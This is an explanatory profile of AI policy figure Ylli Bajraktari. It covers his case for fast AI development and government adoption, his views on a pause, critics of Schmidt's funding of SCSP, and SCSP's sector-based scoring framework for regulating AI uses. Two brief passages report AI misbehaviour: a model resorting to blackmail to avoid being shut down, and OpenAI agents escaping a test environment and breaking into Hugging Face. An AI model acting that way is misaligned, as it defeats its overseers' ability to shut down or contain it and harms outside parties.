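# Ylli Bajraktari on AI safety, regulation and the speed of development

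## Who Bajraktari is and which statements count as his

Ylli Bajraktari is an American national security expert who works on artificial intelligence (AI) policy in Washington. From 2019 to 2021 he ran the staff of the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI), a temporary body that Congress created to advise on AI and defense. Since October 2021 he has led the Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), a think tank that former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt founded and funds. Bajraktari wants the United States to develop AI fast and its government to adopt it widely. He accepts some regulation, mainly by agencies that already oversee particular fields, and wants experts to test the most capable models.

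### From the Pentagon to the commission

Bajraktari emigrated from Kosovo after the war there and studied at George Washington University and Harvard. According to his official biography, SCSP's *Ylli Bajraktari*, he joined the Department of Defense in 2010 and served as country director for Afghanistan and then India. He later assisted General Martin Dempsey, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, and held several posts under Robert Work, the deputy secretary of defense. During the first Trump administration he became chief of staff to the national security adviser, H.R. McMaster.

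The White House period explains much of his later outlook. The National Security Strategy of 2017, which Bajraktari credits mainly to McMaster, dropped the older policy of encouraging China's growth and treated China as a main competitor. Bajraktari told the Washington AI Network (2024) podcast that such government documents lacked "the technology piece," because innovation had moved to private companies after the Cold War. In his view, NSCAI filled that gap. He came to AI through rivalry with China and a worry that the government no longer controlled the technology that would decide that rivalry.

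Between the White House and the commission, he spent time at the National Defense University. He organized the first AI seminar there for rising military and civilian leaders, according to the Potomac Officers Club's speaker profile, *Yll Bajraktari*.

### What NSCAI was for

Congress set up NSCAI in 2018. Bajraktari says it did so because of what lawmakers were hearing from Silicon Valley about the power of the technology, and because China had declared its aim of leading the world in AI by 2030. The commission had 15 members from companies, universities and government. Schmidt chaired it and Work was vice chair. AI Today (2025), a promotional magazine about SCSP, also names Safra Catz of Oracle, Eric Horvitz of Microsoft and Andy Jassy, who then ran Amazon's cloud business, as members.

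Bajraktari stresses that the commission's mandate was narrow. The armed services side of Congress asked it to examine what the national security agencies were doing with AI and what more they could do. The commission was not looking at AI, he said, "for the benefit of humanity or the economy or education or society." Congress had not asked the commissioners about other AI safety issues, such as biased hiring software or children's chatbots, so their silence on these is little evidence of what they thought.

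The commission's 756-page final report appeared in March 2021. Bajraktari calls it "the country's first national security document focused on technology strategy." In it, the commission mainly advised Congress to spend whatever it takes to keep the American lead in innovation, and to use AI responsibly in defense of free societies. Bajraktari groups the deficiencies the commission found into people, computer hardware, government organization, and public funding for basic research.

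Some readers found this lopsided. In *Playing Both Sides*, an article for the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, Winters (2022) complained that the commission paid "lip service" to privacy and accountability and gave Congress no specific recommendations for protecting individuals. EPIC had already warned the commission, in comments on the draft, that without binding limits the technology would soon advance beyond anyone's ability to regulate it. The commission's narrow mandate answers only part of this complaint, because the commissioners went well beyond the defense agencies on industrial policy and could probably have done the same on civil rights. By Bajraktari's account, they argued for three years for a massive public investment in American chip manufacturing.

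Bajraktari measures the report's success by the laws that followed from it. He counts more than 50 pieces of legislation that passed on the basis of the report, and he thinks the most visible is probably the CHIPS Act, the 2022 law that subsidizes semiconductor production in the United States. In September 2021, NSCAI posted a looser figure, saying its work had "inspired hundreds of bills," some of them already law. Both tallies come from the people who did the work, and neither separates laws that NSCAI caused from laws that would have passed anyway. Many others also wanted chip subsidies. Still, the general claim of influence is hard to dismiss, because critics make it too. The Tech Transparency Project, a watchdog group that objects to the influence, says in *Eric Schmidt's Influence Machine Scored with the CHIPS Act* that Schmidt and his "proxies" played a major role in shaping the semiconductor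 legislation.

### How SCSP grew out of it

In the summer of 2021, as the commission's term was running out, Schmidt was writing *The Age of AI* with Henry Kissinger, the former secretary of state, and Daniel Huttenlocher of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Kissinger suggested reviving the Special Studies Project, which he had directed in the 1950s. Nelson Rockefeller conceived the project, and the Rockefeller Brothers Fund paid for it from 1956 to 1960. Its panels of business leaders, officers and academics met to work out what the United States should do about its arms, economy, schools and foreign policy while the Soviet Union was catching up. The panel on military strategy rushed out its findings soon after the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, and President Eisenhower took up many of them, above all a large arms build-up. According to Bajraktari, the collected reports, *Prospect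 for America*, sold 400,000 copies.

Bajraktari admits that he had never heard of the project. He went through its archived minutes, drafted a one-page plan for Schmidt and called Work, his old boss at the Pentagon. The name includes "competitive" because Work wanted competition in the title. He said that "in competition you either win or lose," and that the United States had to win this one.

According to the Tech Transparency Project's *Eric Schmidt Cozies Up to China's AI Industry*, published in April 2024, Bajraktari said that Schmidt and Kissinger liked the Rockefeller model for its "focus on a competitor." Talking about a competitor implies that AI is a contest that one country wins and another loses. If so, every safety measure gives up some ground to the other country, and its supporters must show that it is worth the loss. Someone who thought of AI first as a shared hazard, as many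 people think of pandemics, would put the burden of proof on the developers.

SCSP started work on October 1, 2021, the day NSCAI dissolved. Its six panels cover foreign policy, intelligence, defense, the economy, society and future technology platforms. This remit is much wider than the commission's and includes civil regulation, which lay largely outside NSCAI's mandate. The people were mostly the same. The Tech Transparency Project's *Eric Schmidt’s Expanding Influence Apparatus* counted at least 13 former NSCAI staff at SCSP in December 2022, besides Bajraktari, and found Work on its board of advisers. By 2024 the board also included Mac Thornberry, the former chairman of the House Armed Services Committee, who had recruited Schmidt for the commission. Bajraktari kept a formal channel to government through a seat on the National Artificial Intelligence Advisory Committee, which the Department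 of Commerce manages.

### Schmidt's money and the objection to it

Schmidt funds and chairs SCSP. The think tank is a program of the Eric and Wendy Schmidt Fund for Strategic Innovation, a nonprofit that Schmidt and his wife control, and in 2022 both sat on SCSP's board of managers. Schmidt also has money in AI companies. In *Witness Disclosure Requirement*, a form the House of Representatives requires from witnesses, Schmidt (2023) reported numerous investments and named companies that he served as director, officer or adviser. These included SandboxAQ, which works on AI and quantum technology, and Rebellion Defense, which develops AI for the military. He also declared that in the previous three years neither he nor SCSP had received federal grants or contracts related to the hearing.

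Critics call this a conflict of interest. Winters points out that NSCAI's members included executives of companies that compete for defense contracts and stood to profit from the commission's recommendations. Winters adds that NSCAI refused to follow open-government law until EPIC sued and a court ordered it to open its meetings and records. The government withheld all 38 pages of Schmidt's financial disclosure to the commission. Winters calls SCSP a "privatized version" of the same body. *Ex-Google CEO Criticized After Release of China Report*, a notice from Santa Clara University, also describes an apparent conflict over a report that SCSP published in September 2022. It cites comments that John Pelissero, a scholar of government ethics at the university, gave to the trade magazine *EE Times*.

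The charge is especially relevant to regulation, because an investor in AI companies may gain from light rules. Winters reports that an early SCSP blog post attributed protective AI regulation to "virtue signaling" and "FOMO," the fear of missing out. The Tech Transparency Project quotes what seems to be the same text, SCSP's first newsletter, which warns against "national regulation FOMO" but also calls for a "nuanced approach" to regulation. That position is milder than Winters's summary suggests, though hardly enthusiastic about regulation.

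In a 2024 investigation, the Tech Transparency Project found that the Schmidt fund had put nearly $17 million in 2019 into a vehicle that feeds Hillhouse Capital, a Chinese private equity firm with many AI holdings. It also obtained emails from September 2019 in which an aide at Schmidt's private venture, Schmidt Futures, asked an NSCAI research director, copying in Bajraktari, whom Schmidt might meet "in a personal capacity" on a trip to China. The director agreed to help, but the emails do not show which names, if any, the staff supplied. The group thinks this may have broken rules against using government staff time for private purposes.

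Schmidt's Chinese investments don't fit well with the accusation that SCSP's advice serves his portfolio. His American AI companies could gain from that advice, but a harder line on China would tend to hurt his Chinese holdings. Those holdings are better evidence of inconsistency than of a profit motive.

Direct replies are scarce. SCSP declined to comment to the Tech Transparency Project in 2024. The Washington Times (2022) repeated a Schmidt spokesperson's statement that Schmidt had "fully complied with all necessary disclosure requirements," but that statement was about fellows in government posts, not SCSP. Bajraktari came closer to a justification when he said on the podcast that officials who write AI policy without talking to technologists will produce policies that do not last, because the technology moves fast and private companies lead it. This is a good reason to consult the industry,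 but a weaker one for an investor in the industry to own the institution that arranges the consulting.

Goldman (2025), in *Big AI isn’t just lobbying Washington—it’s joining it*, described SCSP's AI+ Expo of June 2025 and a gala that week as "a parallel AI universe" where people talked about technological supremacy and national survival. Goldman heard no one worry about a new Anthropic model that had resorted to blackmail to avoid being shut down. But one reporter cannot attend every session of such a large expo, and Bajraktari had promised conversations on AI safety and responsible use at the first expo, in 2024.

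None of this makes Bajraktari's views insincere. Winters and the Tech Transparency Project accuse Schmidt, rather than Bajraktari, of having a financial interest, and Bajraktari says his thinking about China predates SCSP. The more realistic worry seems to be that a funder tends to choose a president who already agrees with him, and an organization with that funder and president has little reason to publish the case for slowing down.

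### Whose words are whose

Bajraktari, SCSP and Schmidt often say similar things, so their statements are easy to misattribute. Interviews, speeches and signed articles are best counted as Bajraktari's own, and SCSP's reports, memos and newsletters as positions of the institution. As SCSP's president, he is responsible for those publications, but he may not agree with every sentence in them. The NSCAI report should be attributed to the 15 commissioners, whose staff he directed.

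Schmidt's remarks need the most care. In a December 2021 interview that the Tech Transparency Project quotes, he asked, "Why don't we wait until something bad happens," and proposed working out regulation afterward. Bajraktari said nothing similar in his long 2024 podcast interview, and Schmidt's funding is no reason to attribute the remark to Bajraktari. Statements from SCSP's staff and publicity shouldn't be attributed to him either. For example, AI Today criticizes "outdated and unnecessarily burdensome regulations" in a feature that draws on two SCSP directors, Rama Elluru and Abigail Kukura.

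Bajraktari sometimes distinguishes his own views from SCSP's. On the podcast, he presented a TikTok ban as SCSP's recommendation, using "our" and "we," but introduced a forecast about people working alongside AI "co-pilots" with "I say this personally." When he argues for an SCSP position himself, as he did there for the TikTok ban and for a Pentagon ready for AI by 2025, the position counts as his too. A stray phrase in a transcript deserves less weight than a signed article because spoken remarks are less precise. In the same interview, for example, he dated ChatGPT's release to November 2021, a year too early.

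Several event pages spell Bajraktari's first name "Yll," and the Aspen Security Forum's *Yll Bajraktari* uses both spellings for the same man. Ylber Bajraktari is Ylli's brother. TheBlaze, a conservative outlet, reported that both went from the Obama Pentagon to McMaster's staff. Ylber has also published on the defense of Taiwan, a subject on which SCSP has run war games, so a search for the surname turns up articles that are not Ylli's.

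### Horizontal rules, sector rules and a pause

Horizontal regulation means one set of AI rules for all sectors. The standard example is the European Union's AI Act, which covers both a hospital's diagnostic software and a bank's credit-scoring software using shared definitions, although the duties vary with the risk. Under sector-based governance, the medical regulator oversees the diagnostic software and financial regulators oversee the credit-scoring software, each applying the law of its own field.

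A horizontal law leaves fewer gaps between agencies. Sector regulators already know how to recognize a dangerous medical device or an unfair loan, and they can leave harmless uses alone. They have more trouble with general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT, which are used in every sector and so don't belong to any particular one.

A pause is a halt or slowdown in developing more capable AI systems. Both kinds of regulation can restrict how people use AI while development continues, whereas a pause applies to development itself, whatever the intended use. In 2023 a group of technology executives and researchers proposed a six-month pause, which Schmidt opposed, saying it would "simply benefit China." A person can reject a pause and still want strict rules on use. Others want a pause because they doubt that such rules can keep up with development.

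## The case for speed, against a pause and for government adoption

Schmidt opposed the six-month pause because he thought it would help China. Bajraktari makes a longer argument from the same worry, usually in pieces across interviews and speeches. Put in order, it runs like this:

1. AI is a general technology like electricity, so the economy, the schools and the armed forces will all come to depend on it.
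2. China and other rivals are racing to master it.
3. The country that leads will gain a lasting advantage and set the rules for everyone else.
4. The United States must therefore develop AI quickly, and its government must adopt it quickly.

Evidence can support or undermine Bajraktari's claims about AI, the rivals and the advantage. His conclusion also depends on a judgment about how much risk a lead is worth, which he seldom states explicitly.

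### Electricity, the atomic bomb and 5G

When the host of the Washington AI Network podcast asked about "AI supremacy" in March 2024, Bajraktari put AI in the same category as electricity and nuclear weapons. Electricity changed everything that people later built on it, he said, and a country that fell behind in it would have watched others build their future on it. He usually illustrates this with the lamplighters of New York, whose trade, by his account, disappeared within about five years. Nuclear weapons were probably the second upheaval of this kind, he said, because American scientists and officers "went all in" while an adversary was rushing ahead.

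These two comparisons point to different policies. Electricity made countries richer as it spread through factories and homes, and a country could benefit without keeping it from others. If AI is similar, the United States should care most about how widely and how well Americans use it. With the bomb, it mattered a great deal who had it first, so if AI is more like the bomb, the date on which an American laboratory reaches the next level of capability matters more.

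Bajraktari wants both speed and adoption. In his *Written Statement of Yll Bajraktari*, prepared for a Senate forum in the autumn of 2023, he defined "innovation power" as the ability to invent, adopt and integrate new technologies. In *Ylli Bajraktari Has a New Vision for U.S. Competitiveness*, a sponsored interview, he said that a nation's power increasingly depends on doing these things "as fast as it can in all aspects of life."

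His third comparison, with the mobile network standard 5G, best explains why a lead might last. On the podcast he said that most of the world uses 5G equipment built by China because the United States "closed our eyes for several years" while Beijing subsidized the manufacturer Huawei. SCSP's phrase for this is to "get 5G'd." Networks are expensive to replace, so a country that supplies them early can keep its position for a long time.

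Bajraktari returned to the point at a Harvard forum in October 2026. The Harvard Crimson's *Jake Sullivan, Ylli Bajraktari Warn of Narrowing Gap in AI Development* (2026) reports that he said China steals or copies a technology, builds it at home, scales it up and sells it around the world at very low cost. He named 5G, drones and solar panels as examples, and said, "Industry after industry has been crushed because of the Chinese playbook."

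In the history he describes, whoever has the technology first loses to the country that manufactures it at scale and sells it cheaply. That is a good argument for adoption and exports, but a rather poor one for another part of his case, reaching the next model a few months early. His proposal at Harvard fits this reading, since he asked for closer work with allies on a "common technology stack," or shared base of technology.

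### The same advice from 2023 to 2026

The argument has changed little. SCSP's 2023 preface, *A Letter from the Chair and CEO*, described competition as the think tank's "organizing principle" and called for a "commanding lead" in AI. Bajraktari is the CEO, so the letter counts as his as well as Schmidt's.

In May 2024 SCSP published *Vision for Competitiveness*, a strategy for 2025 to 2030. It describes three courses for the United States: carrying on as before, withdrawing from the world, or mobilizing the technology, economies and armed forces of the free world. SCSP recommends mobilizing. In the sponsored interview about the strategy, Bajraktari said that whoever wins the technology competition will set the global rules, and that losing would make the rest of the century "incredibly challenging" for democracies. He said in AI Today in 2025 that "if we lose here, we will lose on everything."

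That July he welcomed the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, a program to speed up innovation and build data centers. In a statement from SCSP (2025), he said that American security, prosperity and global leadership were now "intertwined with leadership in AI." In a talk reported by Virginia Tech in May 2026, he said the government "is beginning to realize the need to lead with speed."

Bajraktari's confidence in the American lead has weakened, but his advice has stayed the same. Asked on the 2024 podcast whether the United States was still ahead, he answered "Absolutely." At Harvard in October 2026 he still thought it led in the most advanced models, but described the race as increasingly "neck and neck." He could fairly reply that he had warned of a shrinking lead, but it is hard to say what evidence would lead him to recommend going slower.

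### What he has said about a pause

The best-known call for a pause came in March 2023 from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from powerful technologies. The institute's *FAQs about FLI’s Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) explains that the letter sought only a six-month halt in training models larger than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest. Other AI research could continue, and so could the use of products already on the market.

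Bajraktari has no known public statement for or against the letter, though one may exist. He did not mention a pause in his Senate statement that autumn or in the long podcast interview of March 2024. He came closest in the Senate statement, where he said that governments that balance innovation with "safe and responsible AI development" will gain a competitive advantage. A supporter of a pause could agree with that, but in the same statement he asked Congress to appropriate $32 billion for AI research and development outside defense, which suggests that he wanted more development rather than a halt.

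SCSP's own texts support a firmer inference about the institution, which would probably have opposed the pause proposed in 2023. Its *GenAI Assessment*, from that year, warns against "endless debate and hype-driven paralysis," though the passage is about the government, which SCSP feared would miss its chance to steer the technology, and not about the pause letter. The same text warns that an "unrestrained arms race" over AI could be destabilizing. *Vision for Competitiveness* is stronger evidence. It urges a national effort to reach artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across most kinds of work, and says that discussion of AGI should not focus mainly on the risks. It also recommends spending on protection against misuse and against systems that don't do what their makers intend.

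The proposals of 2026 are harder to dismiss with the competition argument. Anthropic proposed a pause that would start only if leading laboratories in several countries stopped together and others could verify it. Fudan University notes in an analysis that this would require both the United States and China. The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* reports that in July, people working in AI asked the US government to make sure that slowing down will be possible later. They feared that AI would speed up its own development beyond anyone's control.

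Bajraktari's argument counts against the United States pausing alone, because it would lose ground to China. But his claims about rivals and advantage give him no reason to object to a verified pause by both countries, which would leave the gap between them roughly unchanged. He could still doubt that China would comply, and his account of Chinese theft suggests that he might. The Center for American Progress, a think tank, answers that such an agreement needs "mutual self-interest" rather than mutual trust.

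At the Harvard forum, Jake Sullivan, national security adviser under President Biden, said he did not think China was ready for an agreement on "pacing the frontier," but expected some diplomacy eventually. The Harvard Crimson reports no answer from Bajraktari on this, but a short news story leaves out a lot, so the lack of one is little evidence of his opinion.

### An AI-ready military by 2025

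The argument for speed includes government adoption because a country with the best laboratories still gets little security from them if its agencies can't buy or use what the laboratories make. NSCAI therefore wanted the armed forces to be ready for AI by 2025.

The podcast's host described this as a call for the Pentagon to be "combat ready" by 2025, but Bajraktari meant routine use of AI. He said it should work in the background, as electricity does when someone walks into a room. The department would be ready when its people no longer had to say they needed to buy more software, hire more people or change the procurement system.

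He also described how the military would use AI. SCSP's military strategy, Offset-X, has three elements: superiority in software, large numbers of cheap drones that communicate with one another, and teams of people and machines. Bajraktari expected AI to assist soldiers and analysts as a "co-pilot" for about three years. After that, he thought, the systems would probably take the lead because they would be better and faster, while people set priorities from the background.

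When the host asked whether this would make the military safer, Bajraktari said "100 percent," because soldiers could stay farther from the front line. That answer addresses only the safety of one's own troops, not what happens when a system picks the wrong target or when two sides' systems react to each other faster than commanders can follow. He advised ordinary users to build trust by trying the models and noticing their errors. This works well for drafting a performance evaluation, where the user can read the result, but badly where mistakes are rare, hard to see or lethal.

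The Pentagon probably missed the 2025 goal as Bajraktari defined it. Episode titles in SCSP's *Sitemap* (2026) show that in early 2026 it was still releasing podcasts on reforming defense acquisition and on the government's shortage of technical talent. Those are two of the obstacles he said would be gone. His remark in May 2026 that the government was "beginning to realize" the need for speed also suggests that the work was unfinished. No official verdict seems to settle whether the Pentagon met the goal.

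Training was part of the problem. In March 2025 SCSP and the online education company Coursera launched a course for mid-level managers in national security agencies. Nandita Balakrishnan, an SCSP director, told AI Today that students and senior leaders already had courses but there was "nothing in the middle." At Virginia Tech, Bajraktari said the days when an intelligence agency employee could spend 20 years gathering information in the same secure room were "long gone," and that officials had to learn to build and use new tools.

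The government has already adopted some AI, and this has brought its own risks. Elbaum (2026), in *The Pentagon's AI Edge Is Being Distilled Away*, warns that adversaries can copy the logic of the publicly released models beneath the Pentagon's systems without breaking into those systems. Fast adoption of commercial AI can therefore give the military a tool that offers little advantage over adversaries.

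### TikTok and the limits of speed

Bajraktari does not want every technology to spread quickly. On the podcast he supported banning TikTok unless its Chinese owner, ByteDance, sold it. His first reason was national security, since a platform from America's main competitor could influence what Americans see and believe. His second was reciprocity, because China blocks American platforms. He expected Chinese shopping and finance apps to raise the same problem.

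He would have accepted a sale of TikTok if the company cut its ties to ByteDance, kept its data centers in the United States, followed American law and had American leadership. He doubted that China would ever hand over the algorithm that chooses the videos. He preferred a slow separation done properly to a rushed one that would end in years of lawsuits.

His position on TikTok shows that he will accept a severe restriction on a popular product before anyone has proved a particular harm. It doesn't show that he would accept one on an American AI company, because the reciprocity argument isn't about product safety and the security argument depends on who owns the app. Similarly, his support for export controls on advanced chips shows that he is willing to slow AI development in China, which strengthens the American position, while a pause at home would weaken it.

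### Is there a race, and does winning it last?

Few people dispute that AI is a general technology, but the nature of the race is more contested. In written testimony to a House committee in April 2026, Kyle Chan argued that Chinese policymakers treat AI as a general-purpose technology and are not aiming chiefly at AGI. He wrote that the United States would hold the decisive advantage if the competition were only about computing power and reaching AGI. Xue Lan, in a conversation with Senator Bernie Sanders published by Tsinghua University, went further and called the story of an AI race between the two countries inaccurate. A Chinese scholar has some reason to play down the rivalry, but Chan's argument doesn't depend on China having good intentions. If China is competing mainly to use AI widely, that strengthens Bajraktari's case for adoption but weakens his comparison with the bomb.

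The United States and China are certainly competing in some way. Hajdari (2026) reports in *As the West mulls slowing AI down, will China follow suit* that China spent the year closing the gap and betting on open-source models. In October 2026, Sullivan put the American lead at about six months. Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*, published earlier that year, put it at two to three months, down from 12 to 14 months, even though the United States had since tightened its export controls.

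A gap this small can support either side of the argument. A six-month halt by the United States alone could use up the entire lead, as opponents of a pause fear. But if rivals can catch up within months, being first may not bring a lasting advantage. According to the Asia Society's analysis, AI development has no finish line, and the American nuclear monopoly lasted four years. The Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, expects that if an American laboratory built superintelligence, Chinese ones could follow closely unless the first advantage were immediately decisive. *'Winning' AI Arms Races* asks supporters of racing what they would do with a lead of a year or two.

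Andrew Lohn describes the steps between developing AI and benefiting from it in *Artificial Intelligence in Competition*, a September 2026 report from CSET, a research center at Georgetown University. A country has to develop AI, deploy it, gain a specific advantage from it, and then turn that advantage into something it wants, such as profit or victory in war, and it can fail at any step. Lohn expects some decisive advantages, but thinks other bottlenecks and an adversary's countermeasures will limit their number. He also thinks the lead in AI may be "too small and fleeting" to provide many. Bajraktari's work on adoption deals with deployment, and Offset-X at least describes what the military advantage would be, but his claim that losing on AI means losing on everything skips the remaining steps.

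Bajraktari's best reply is to drop the claim that the race ends in a permanent prize and keep the 5G example. A country can be worse off for falling behind even if nobody ever wins. CNAS (2026), a Washington security think tank, argues that the worldwide spread of advanced Chinese models threatens American security however large the American lead is. On this view, the United States needs good models that its allies will want to use, and a long halt by itself would leave the market to China. I find this much more convincing than the claim about a permanent prize, but it supports staying competitive, which demands less than going as fast as possible.

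### Whether race talk makes AI less safe

Critics also say that talk of a race helps to create one. On CFR's *The Myth of the AI Race, With Alvin Wang Graylin*, Graylin rejects the argument that the United States must develop AI as fast as possible because China won't slow down. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* traces how officials came to believe that AGI was near and that whoever built it first would dominate. If both governments believe this, each has a reason to speed up and to distrust any offer of restraint from the other.

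It is difficult to measure how much American talk has changed Chinese behavior. China set its goal of leading the world in AI by 2030 before NSCAI existed, so Bajraktari did not create the rivalry. But that goal doesn't prove that China would refuse limits that applied to both countries.

There is better evidence that competition weakens caution inside companies. Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI wrote in September 2026 that no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at maximum speed for much longer, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). OpenAI's agents had recently escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and the company had paused parts of its development. Experts told Fortune (2026) that no company can credibly slow down alone, because less cautious rivals would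 gain ground. Many of those rivals are American, so less talk about China would remove only some of the pressure.

Sullivan raised the safety objection at Harvard, saying that the most important race may be to avoid a "race to the bottom" in which neither country will take safety measures for fear of losing. Bajraktari would presumably answer, as he did in the Senate, that safe development is itself an advantage. This is plausible when safety makes customers and agencies more willing to use AI, but less so when a safety measure causes months of delay and a competitor skips it, which is the case that worries Pachocki.

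Vigers and Lall's *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security* reports on a 2025 survey that Gallup conducted with the think tank SCSP. In it, 80% of American adults wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if development slowed, and only 9% preferred maximum speed with fewer rules. Yet 79% also thought it important for the United States to have more advanced AI than other countries. Gallup did not ask which rules people wanted, and the question was not about a pause, so the result supports safeguards more clearly than it supports stopping.

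At Virginia Tech, Bajraktari complained that too many people dwell on the negatives of AI and often misunderstand it. Gallup's *SCSP American Priorities for AI* (2026) surveyed 3,152 adults in June and found that 68% called themselves at least somewhat knowledgeable about AI, up from 60% a year earlier, but trust stayed low and optimism about AI's economic effects fell. Self-reported knowledge is a weak measure, but the figures suggest that familiarity alone won't produce the fast adoption Bajraktari wants.

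## Regulating AI by sector and by consequence

SCSP treats public mistrust of AI as a reason for some regulation. *An American Approach to AI Governance*, a chapter of its 2022 report *Mid-Decade Challenges to National Competitiveness*, warned that mistrust could keep people from using beneficial AI and lead to a backlash of heavy-handed rules. The detailed proposals on regulation are SCSP's rather than Bajraktari's own statements.

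### Four principles from 2022

SCSP wants the government to regulate uses of AI sector by sector, because a system's risks depend on where people use it. It pointed to existing work at the Food and Drug Administration on machine learning in medical devices and at the Federal Aviation Administration on AI in aircraft. It argued that a central regulator with power over many kinds of use would be inefficient, but that agencies should still share what they learn, since lessons from self-driving cars may apply to AI in medical equipment.

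The principle of modernizing existing regulators follows from this. These agencies know their fields, but they predate modern AI and may lack specialists, computing infrastructure and training. SCSP expected the agencies to get these resources only if political leaders made AI a priority.

SCSP also wants regulators to focus on high-consequence uses, because no agency can examine every use of AI. In 2022 it mainly meant uses that could cause major harm, such as widespread discrimination or violations of due process. By 2023 it also included uses with large benefits, which a regulator might want to encourage.

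Finally, SCSP wants to supplement regulation with stronger non-regulatory governance, such as voluntary codes, independent audits and pressure from civil society. These can change faster than laws and deal with lesser harms.

In the same chapter, SCSP made an exception to the sector approach and asked Congress for a federal privacy law covering all sectors, because companies collect and combine personal data across them. It also wanted people harmed by high-risk AI to be able to find out why and to appeal. These proposals address part of EPIC's complaint that NSCAI had offered little to protect individuals.

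### How the 2023 framework sorts AI uses

SCSP still needed a way to tell which uses are highly consequential. In November 2023 it published the *Framework for Identifying Highly Consequential AI Use Cases* with the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory. A regulator can apply it to a use it foresees, to a product under development, or to a system that has already had a serious effect. There are four steps:

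1. **Filter.** The regulator checks for foreseeable harm to, for example, health, safety or fundamental rights, and for substantial benefits. If it finds neither, the review ends.
2. **Score.** The regulator scores the harms and the benefits in parallel.
3. **Decide.** The regulator uses the scores to judge whether the use is highly consequential. If it is, the regulator chooses a response, which could be an incentive, a safeguard or a ban.
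4. **Reassess.** The regulator repeats the exercise from time to time, since the system or its surroundings may change.

Each of the ten categories of harm has a matching category of benefit. The examples here come from the appendix, where SCSP also explains when to give a high or low score.

| Harm | Benefit | Example of each |
|---|---|---|
| Physical injury | Physical health | Missed tumor; earlier diagnosis |
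| Emotional or psychological injury | Emotional or psychological health | Addiction; companionship |
| Opportunity loss | Opportunity access | Biased hiring; fairer hiring |
| Economic loss | Economic access | Unfair denial of credit; fair access to credit |
| Liberty loss | Liberty protection | Wrongful arrest; less biased sentencing |
| Privacy loss | Privacy protection | Data collection without consent; fraud detection |
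| Negative environmental impact | Positive environmental impact | Needless carbon emissions; disaster prediction |
| Manipulation | Incentivization | Disinformation; personalized teaching |
| Social detriment | Social improvement | Election interference; automated fact-checking |
| Operational degradation | Operational improvement | Loss of skills; higher productivity |

For each specific harm, the regulator scores four factors of severity:

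- scale, or how acute the harm is
- scope, or how widely it spreads
- disproportionality, or whether some groups suffer more than others
- duration

It then scores four factors of likelihood:

- probability
- frequency
- lack of detectability, or the chance that nobody finds a fault in time to prevent the harm
- lack of optionality, or how little choice people have about being subject to the system

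Benefits have four impact factors (scale, scope, duration and proportionality, meaning how evenly groups share the benefit) and two likelihood factors (probability and frequency).

The regulator can use words from "very low" to "very high" or numbers from 1 to 5. With numbers, the calculation in Appendix 2 divides each group of scores by its highest possible total and multiplies the results:

- Harm magnitude = (sum of severity scores ÷ 20) × (sum of likelihood scores ÷ 20)
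- Benefit magnitude = (sum of impact scores ÷ 20) × (sum of likelihood scores ÷ 10)

The result is 0.04 if every score is 1, 0.36 if every score is 3, and 1 if every score is 5. The regulator can then average the results for the specific harms in each category, weighting some more than others if it wishes.

SCSP cautions that a score of 4 does not mean exactly twice as much as a 2, but adding and multiplying the scores treats them as real quantities. The results can help with rough comparisons, though small differences between them mean little.

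To reach a decision, SCSP suggests asking whether any harm category exceeds a threshold X, whether one or more exceed a threshold Y, and whether all harms together exceed a threshold Z. The regulator can also ask:

- Do total harms exceed total benefits?
- Does any kind of harm overwhelmingly outweigh the benefits?
- Is any benefit large enough to justify the use despite the harms?
- Do many small effects add up to something important?

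SCSP leaves the values of X, Y and Z to each regulator, along with the choice of which questions matter most.

### Scoring an AI that prescribes acne treatment

Suppose a company wants its AI to prescribe acne treatments without a doctor's visit. The AI can choose only from a short list of creams and gels. A physician approves every prescription at first, and later checks only a weekly sample.

The scores below are illustrative and do not come from SCSP. They are for the case where the physician has moved to weekly checks, and are listed in the same order as the factors above.

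| Effect and category | Severity or impact | Likelihood | Magnitude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong diagnosis (physical injury) | 2+2+2+2 = 8 of 20 | 2+2+4+1 = 9 of 20 | 0.40 × 0.45 = 0.18 |
| Severe skin reaction (physical injury) | 3+1+2+2 = 8 of 20 | 1+1+2+1 = 5 of 20 | 0.40 × 0.25 = 0.10 |
| Leak of medical data (privacy loss) | 3+4+2+5 = 14 of 20 | 2+1+4+3 = 10 of 20 | 0.70 × 0.50 = 0.35 |
| Easier access to treatment (physical health) | 2+3+3+4 = 12 of 20 | 4+3 = 7 of 10 | 0.60 × 0.70 = 0.42 |

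The two physical harms average 0.14. Adding 0.35 for privacy brings total harm to 0.49, slightly more than the benefit of 0.42. But a medical regulator might reasonably give double weight to the physical categories. With the same scores, harm would then be 0.63 and benefit 0.84, so the benefit would outweigh the harm.

The threshold, X, matters just as much. If X is 0.3, the privacy risk alone makes the use highly consequential. If X is 0.4, no category of harm is enough to make it so, although the regulator could still single out the AI for its benefits.

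Another problem with averaging is that adding a harm can lower a category's score. The physical harm category would score 0.18 if wrong diagnosis were the only harm listed, but adding the skin reaction lowers it to 0.14. SCSP also allows a weighted sum, which avoids this problem but tends to produce higher totals when regulators list more harms.

The example also shows why reassessment is useful. While a physician approves every prescription, the score for lack of detectability might be 1 instead of 4, which would cut the magnitude of wrong diagnosis from 0.18 to 0.12. Loosening that supervision would then raise the magnitude by half, even if the AI stayed the same.

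The framework works better as a checklist than as a formula. SCSP advises regulators to record their reasons at every step and to keep a public registry of the uses they have assessed, where people can comment. With such a record, a critic could at least see that the weight given to physical health decided the case, and dispute that weight.

### Scores or lists: the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act also sorts uses by risk, but the law itself lists high-risk uses, such as AI for hiring and credit scoring. SCSP contrasted its framework with such a "static list," which it thought too rigid for a changing technology. But in a one-page summary, SCSP wrote that its risk-based approach "aligns with" the Act.

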